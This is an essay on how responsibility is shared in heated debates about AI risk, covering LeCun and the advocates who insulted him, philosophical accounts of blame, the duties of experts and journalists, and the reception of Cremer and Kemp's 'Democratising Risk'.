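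After the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, said he had been wrong to give some proposed measures low priority. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who has criticised the movement from within, distinguished his share of the blame from his ability to fix the problem. Posting as CarlaZoeC, Cremer wrote that it would be "ridiculous" to think him "at fault alone", but that he could easily have made sure somebody acted, because he could delegate more easily than others. Critch's regret about not speaking up for LeCun is similar, since other advocates might have listened to Critch.

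Causing something also takes more than coming before it. Readers of Critch's post argued about whether OpenAI deserved credit for alerting the public to AI risk by releasing ChatGPT. One of them passed on the argument that OpenAI deserves little credit if another company would soon have alarmed people anyway. The same reasoning applies to blame. If insults never make anyone less dismissive, then among critics who were insulted and became more dismissive,

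share for whom insults made the difference = [P(more dismissive | insulted) − P(more dismissive | not insulted)] ÷ P(more dismissive | insulted)

Suppose that 60% of insulted critics become more dismissive, compared with 45% of similar critics who aren't insulted. Then the insults made the difference for a quarter of the insulted critics who became more dismissive, but we couldn't tell whether LeCun was in that quarter.

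### The argument from provocation

Nobody in the discussion of Critch's post set out in full the argument that rude advocates reduce LeCun's responsibility. It needs four premises:

1. LeCun repeated claims that others had refuted, and he should have known this.
2. Advocates had insulted him.
3. He would have argued better if they hadn't.
4. People are less culpable for a wrong if someone provoked them into it.

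LeCun's claim that existential threats have to be explicitly designed is the one most plausibly refuted. He said much the same about AI in 2023 without having answered Russell's example of climate change. That example refutes the general claim, but LeCun could still defend a narrower one about AI. So his fault was repeating a claim without answering an objection, which is less serious than repeating something he knew to be false. If his claims were sound, he needs no excuse for repeating them.

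There is some evidence that advocates insulted him, but little that this made his arguments worse. Even if it did, the last premise is doubtful in his case. English law long allowed provocation to reduce murder to manslaughter, but traditionally only if the killer had suddenly lost self-control. A similar excuse might cover an angry reply written a minute after an insult, but not a claim repeated in interviews years later, when the speaker has had plenty of time to calm down and check it.

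A more general version of this point is that an explanation is not an excuse. Greed explains many frauds but doesn't excuse them. An explanation becomes an excuse when it shows that the person lacked control, could not have known better or had no reasonable alternative. If a passenger jumps from a recklessly driven car in fear of his life and breaks a leg, we blame the driver, because jumping was reasonable. But LeCun had better options than repeating a weak argument, since he could have ignored the rude advocates and answered Bengio.

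An insult can still partly excuse a rude reply. When Yudkowsky brought up teenage depression and LeCun's job at Facebook, an angry retort would have been easy to forgive. But the insult gave LeCun no reason to think that engineers can control a superintelligence, so it excuses a bad argument much less than it excuses rudeness. And if advocates' insults excuse LeCun, then his "Yuddite" joke also excuses some of theirs.

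### Why blame need not be a fixed sum

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that people wrongly imagine responsibility as a pie, so that each person's slice shrinks as more people share it. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman is as responsible as if he had acted alone.

The case is harder if it takes both bullets to kill the victim. Zimmerman thought each gunman was still fully responsible. A later philosopher who accepts most of his argument thinks each is less responsible, because each only contributed to the death. But the second gunman's guilt doesn't reduce the first's responsibility, which would be the same if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by itself.

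The LessWrong commenter who was more willing to blame others as well than to blame LeCun less was not being inconsistent. Advocates can be fully to blame for their insults while LeCun is fully to blame for failing to answer an objection. The insults could reduce his responsibility only by impairing his judgement, which a long illness could also do.

Some things related to blame, such as compensation, do come in fixed amounts. If two people cause a $1,000 loss and one pays $600, the other owes only $400. Readers' attention is also limited. An article with nine paragraphs on rude advocates and one on LeCun's mistakes may leave readers thinking the advocates were the main problem, even if every sentence is true. The complaint that Critch gave LeCun "too much credit" makes more sense as a complaint about emphasis.

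It is also hard to divide responsibility among a crowd. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the measure

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one person. Suppose 20 people insult a critic and 15 insults would have been enough to make him give up on the debate. Five others would have to stay silent before any one insult mattered, so each person's responsibility is one sixth. If only 15 people had insulted him, each would score 1. The measure may be a good description of how much difference each person made, but as a measure of guilt it would let people excuse themselves by joining a larger mob.

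Critch's post doesn't treat earlier and later actors consistently. He blamed Microsoft for deploying AI recklessly while remaining "positive" about OpenAI, and a reader objected that Microsoft could do so only because OpenAI had made a predictable decision to work with it. In LeCun's case, Critch blamed the people who had acted earlier. He could answer that insulting someone is wrong and forming a partnership isn't, but then his verdict would depend on who behaved badly rather than on who set events in motion.

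### What public experts owe

When a patient insults a doctor, the doctor still owes the patient an accurate diagnosis. Experts who speak in public have a similar duty to be accurate even when insulted, because their audience relies on them and usually can't check what they say. Someone who repeats a bad argument to friends misleads fewer people, and the friends had no special reason to defer to that person. The experts' duty comes from the audience's reliance rather than from a degree, so it applies to Yudkowsky as much as to LeCun or Hinton.

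It is reasonable to ask experts for one careful public reply to the best-known objection, which they can point to afterwards, and for a correction when they find a mistake. They can't have a duty to answer everyone, since a famous scientist receives more objections than anybody could read.

Experts should also make clear whose argument they are answering. When the journalist Tom Chivers expressed frustration with LeCun, a LessWrong member suggested that LeCun might be answering the public's cruder fears because far more people hold them. That would be a sensible priority, but if LeCun doesn't say so, listeners may think he has refuted Russell's argument when he has only refuted a scenario from a film.

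### What journalists and employers owe

Journalists choose which people the public hears as experts, and they can easily help readers by stating what a guest has studied and who pays them. In experiments by van Antwerpen and colleagues, readers used information about a scientist's field when the article gave it. An interviewer should also ask the guest to answer the strongest known objection to their view.

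Ignorance of that objection isn't always an excuse. If a doctor skips compulsory training about a drug and then harms a patient with it, she is responsible even though she didn't know of the danger, because she could have foreseen that missing the training might lead to harm. A journalist who interviews LeCun or Yudkowsky without reading any of their critics is in a similar position, though much less is at stake in a single article.

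Members of the Effective Altruism Forum have argued about whether people criticised in academic journals get a fair chance to answer. One member wanted journals to send the person criticised the paper and its data in advance, and to print a short reply. An academic recalled sending the journal *Ethics* a reply to one of its articles. The referees agreed with the criticisms but rejected the reply because they thought the errors were obvious and the article should never have been published. This left the article's readers without the correction. Guaranteeing a reply could make a weak response look respectable, but editors could reduce this problem by keeping replies short or linking to replies hosted elsewhere.

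It is less clear what Meta owed the public while LeCun worked there. If employers had to answer for everything their scientists said, they would have a reason to silence them, and Anthropic could have stopped Hubinger from confirming Coxon's fears. A narrower duty would be to make clear when a scientist speaks for the company, correct false claims about its products and tolerate honest dissent.

Companies shouldn't be able to escape this duty by keeping themselves ignorant. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 people. A judge threw out manslaughter cases against senior employees, partly because the company's internal communication was so poor that prosecutors couldn't show these employees knew of earlier incidents. An AI company whose press office never talks to its safety researchers could likewise say truthfully that nobody in the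 press office knew a reassuring statement was false.

### Whether a group answers for its rudest members

A founder of Mechanize complained that a prominent member of the effective altruism community had called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting an AI company. Another member thought the attack was unreasonable, but blamed only the person who wrote it and denied that she spoke for the movement. That view seems right, if incomplete. People aren't responsible for how others express a shared belief, and nobody can expel a stranger from a movement that has no membership list.

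Members of a movement become partly responsible for hostility when they encourage it or could easily stop it. A pseudonymous attack on the philosopher Émile Torres, a harsh critic of effective altruism, had 185 points on the movement's forum when one member objected to its popularity (*Émile P. Torres's history of dishonesty and harassment*). Another reader first assumed that the author wrote in good faith, but came to suspect that the author was misrepresenting their identity. People who upvoted the post gave it a larger audience, so they had some duty to check its accusations.

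Moderators have more control than ordinary members. In another discussion, they banned a user for a month for speculating about Torres's mental health and deliberately using the wrong pronouns. One member noticed that the moderators' announcement would have had a score of −1 without his own strong upvote. An outsider could reasonably blame the user for the abuse and credit the moderators for acting, but still wonder about the people who downvoted the announcement.

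### Motivation gaps

In 2024 the blogger titotal, who is sceptical of AI risk, explained why so much criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy. People who believe that AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to write careful articles, raise money and prepare answers to objections, while people who doubt it usually move on to something else. The doubters who do write tend to have another motive, such as anger at the movement, political rivalry or the fun of mocking it. Titotal admits to writing partly out of annoyance and partly for entertainment.

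Titotal thinks newcomers to AI risk make a mistake when they compare a professional advocate with an angry critic on social media and conclude that the critics have no good arguments. The essay compares this with religion. Missionaries go door to door with well-prepared arguments, but atheists rarely do, because few think it worth the trouble. Someone who waited for an atheist to knock, then looked online and found only crude jokes, might conclude that atheism had no good arguments.

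To see how large the effect could be, suppose each camp has 1,000 people and the same proportion of angry ones.

| | Advocates | Doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Calm people | 900 | 900 |
| Share of calm people who publish | 20% | 1% |
| Angry people | 100 | 100 |
| Share of angry people who publish | 30% | 30% |
| Hostile share of published articles | 30 of 210 (14%) | 30 of 39 (77%) |

With these numbers, the doubters look far nastier, although the two groups have the same temperament. This assumes that equal shares of both groups are angry. Nobody has measured those shares, so there could also be a real difference between the groups.

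Titotal argues that readers should allow for the criticism that calm doubters never wrote, not that the less motivated side is usually right. The scientists who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than their doubters, and they were correct. Titotal recommends paying neutral people to study the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, and giving more attention to careful critics. The philosopher David Thorstad's peer-reviewed argument against an intelligence explosion had attracted only a few comments on the forum, while a hostile magazine article by another philosopher, Leif Wenar, had prompted a long debate.

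Some replies to Wenar were harsh. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism* objects, with some justification, that Wenar guessed at the motives of Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, and imagined him wanting to be "the hero". But its title is contemptuous too. The attention Wenar received gives the next critic a reason to be rude, and the people who ignored Thorstad are partly responsible for that.

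One forum member doubted that motivation explains so much, arguing that careful scholars and writers of nasty articles are different kinds of people and that funding wouldn't turn one into the other. Someone else replied that motivation might be necessary for careful work but not sufficient. Timnit Gebru is hard to place in either group, because she writes rigorous papers on her own research and brief, hostile posts about effective altruists. According to another commenter, effective altruists respond to the posts and ignore the papers.

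Titotal also predicted that companies would fund sceptics once regulation threatened their profits, and that paid criticism would probably be calmer. The AI industry's spending on the 2026 elections partly fits the first prediction, but Sankar's attack on effective altruists shows that critics with a commercial interest aren't always polite.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

In 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as JWS described growing hostility on Twitter between people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. JWS thought the hostility had increased after that May's statement on extinction risk from AI, and that it was "mainly one-directional", coming from the ethics side. JWS feared that staying silent would let hostile critics win over the public, and suggested that safety advocates might have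 to retaliate. Someone replied that they should first find out whether the loudest people influenced anyone who mattered.

JWS offered this as an impression and acknowledged that it might come from watching for attacks more than before. Safety advocates are likely to see more of the insults aimed at their own side, because their friends share and complain about them. Twitter also doesn't show a representative sample of either camp.

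A count of insults would also miss dismissal, such as the label "near termist", which Critch criticised his own side for using. *AI Risks* (2023) observes that the factions in the AI debate sometimes attack each other in public but more often "tout their viewpoints without acknowledging alternatives". Someone who has felt ignored for years may eventually shout, and an observer who starts counting then will miss the earlier dismissal.

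JWS separated hostility from substance in a forum thread that Griffes (2023) started about Cremer's magazine article *How effective altruists ignored risk*. JWS found "very legitimate concerns" alongside "a few potshots" and hoped Cremer would keep talking to the community.

### How Cremer and Kemp's criticism was received

Cremer's best-known criticism came earlier, in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), which argued that methods for studying existential risk were not yet good enough and might even increase the danger. At the time, Cremer worked at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge, both in centres that study such risks. They objected that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field and defined existential risk using moral views that most people don't share, such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future.

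*Democratising Risk* was the most emotionally draining paper Cremer and Kemp had ever written, according to Cremer's forum post of the same name. They consulted more than 20 reviewers and produced 28 versions. Some reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the paper, while others accused them of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Senior scholars warned them privately that criticising central figures could cost them funding, and some tried to stop publication. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear about funding was justified.

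The funders who replied offered reassurance. MacAskill apologised for what the paper's writers had gone through and offered to support critical research. Another funder said the paper would not count against them in his decisions, and someone else wrote that whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The promises were welcome, but people may still hold back if they believe a funder will punish them, even if the funder doesn't intend to.

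The paper also received ordinary criticism. A commenter called Rubi found it poorly argued because it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, such as the case for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to raise open questions, and that nobody demanded that more orthodox work answer every objection. An anonymous supporter of the paper then hinted that Rubi might be a senior academic using a false name. The academic denied being Rubi, and a moderator rebuked the supporter for rudeness.

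The idea of demanding more evidence from critics already existed in the movement. In *Response to Criticism*, the blogger Sarah Constantin (2017) reported that Benjamin Todd, who later scored the AI forecasts, thought criticism should meet a high burden of proof because false accusations had destroyed organisations. Constantin doubted that this was a good policy but accepted that Todd was not against criticism in general. The rule is reasonable for accusations of fraud, but applying it to a paper about research methods protects whichever methods are already popular.

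Torres's name did not appear on the paper, and forum members later disagreed about whether Torres had been a co-author. One said so and called the omission deceptive, while another denied it. A third thought that Torres's involvement would make the reviewers' suspicion easier to understand, since Torres had attacked their colleagues. This is the same argument from provocation that was made about LeCun, now applied to the reviewers. An old quarrel with one author might excuse a reviewer for reading the draft warily, but it would not justify threatening the other authors' funding.

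Cremer and Kemp (2024) eventually published the work as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, so the pressure didn't suppress it. But the chapter doesn't show how much the dispute harmed them or how many other people decided not to write.

### Why counting insults cannot settle it

Most of the pressure that Cremer described was private and may have involved few insults. A senior scholar can damage a junior researcher's career with a polite email, while a junior researcher without that power may resort to an angry post. A count of public insults would make the junior researcher look worse. It would also leave out the rudeness that, according to Critch, LeCun received in private.

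Nobody can count the criticism that people withheld out of fear, either. When a reader of a later critique of effective altruism asked for examples, its authors made this point. They were right that suppressed work leaves little trace, but they could have given the same reply if nobody had suppressed anything. An anonymous survey could ask researchers in both camps what they had decided not to publish and why, and compare their fears with what funders actually did.

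Researchers who wanted to compare how safety advocates and ethics researchers behave in public would need to take a random sample of exchanges, have each message judged by people who didn't know which side had written it, and calculate the share of each camp's messages that were hostile. From this we would learn only which camp was ruder on average. If safety advocates were hostile in 5% of their messages and ethics researchers in 10%, we still wouldn't know who had started a particular quarrel, who could most easily have ended it, or whether the insult was excusable.
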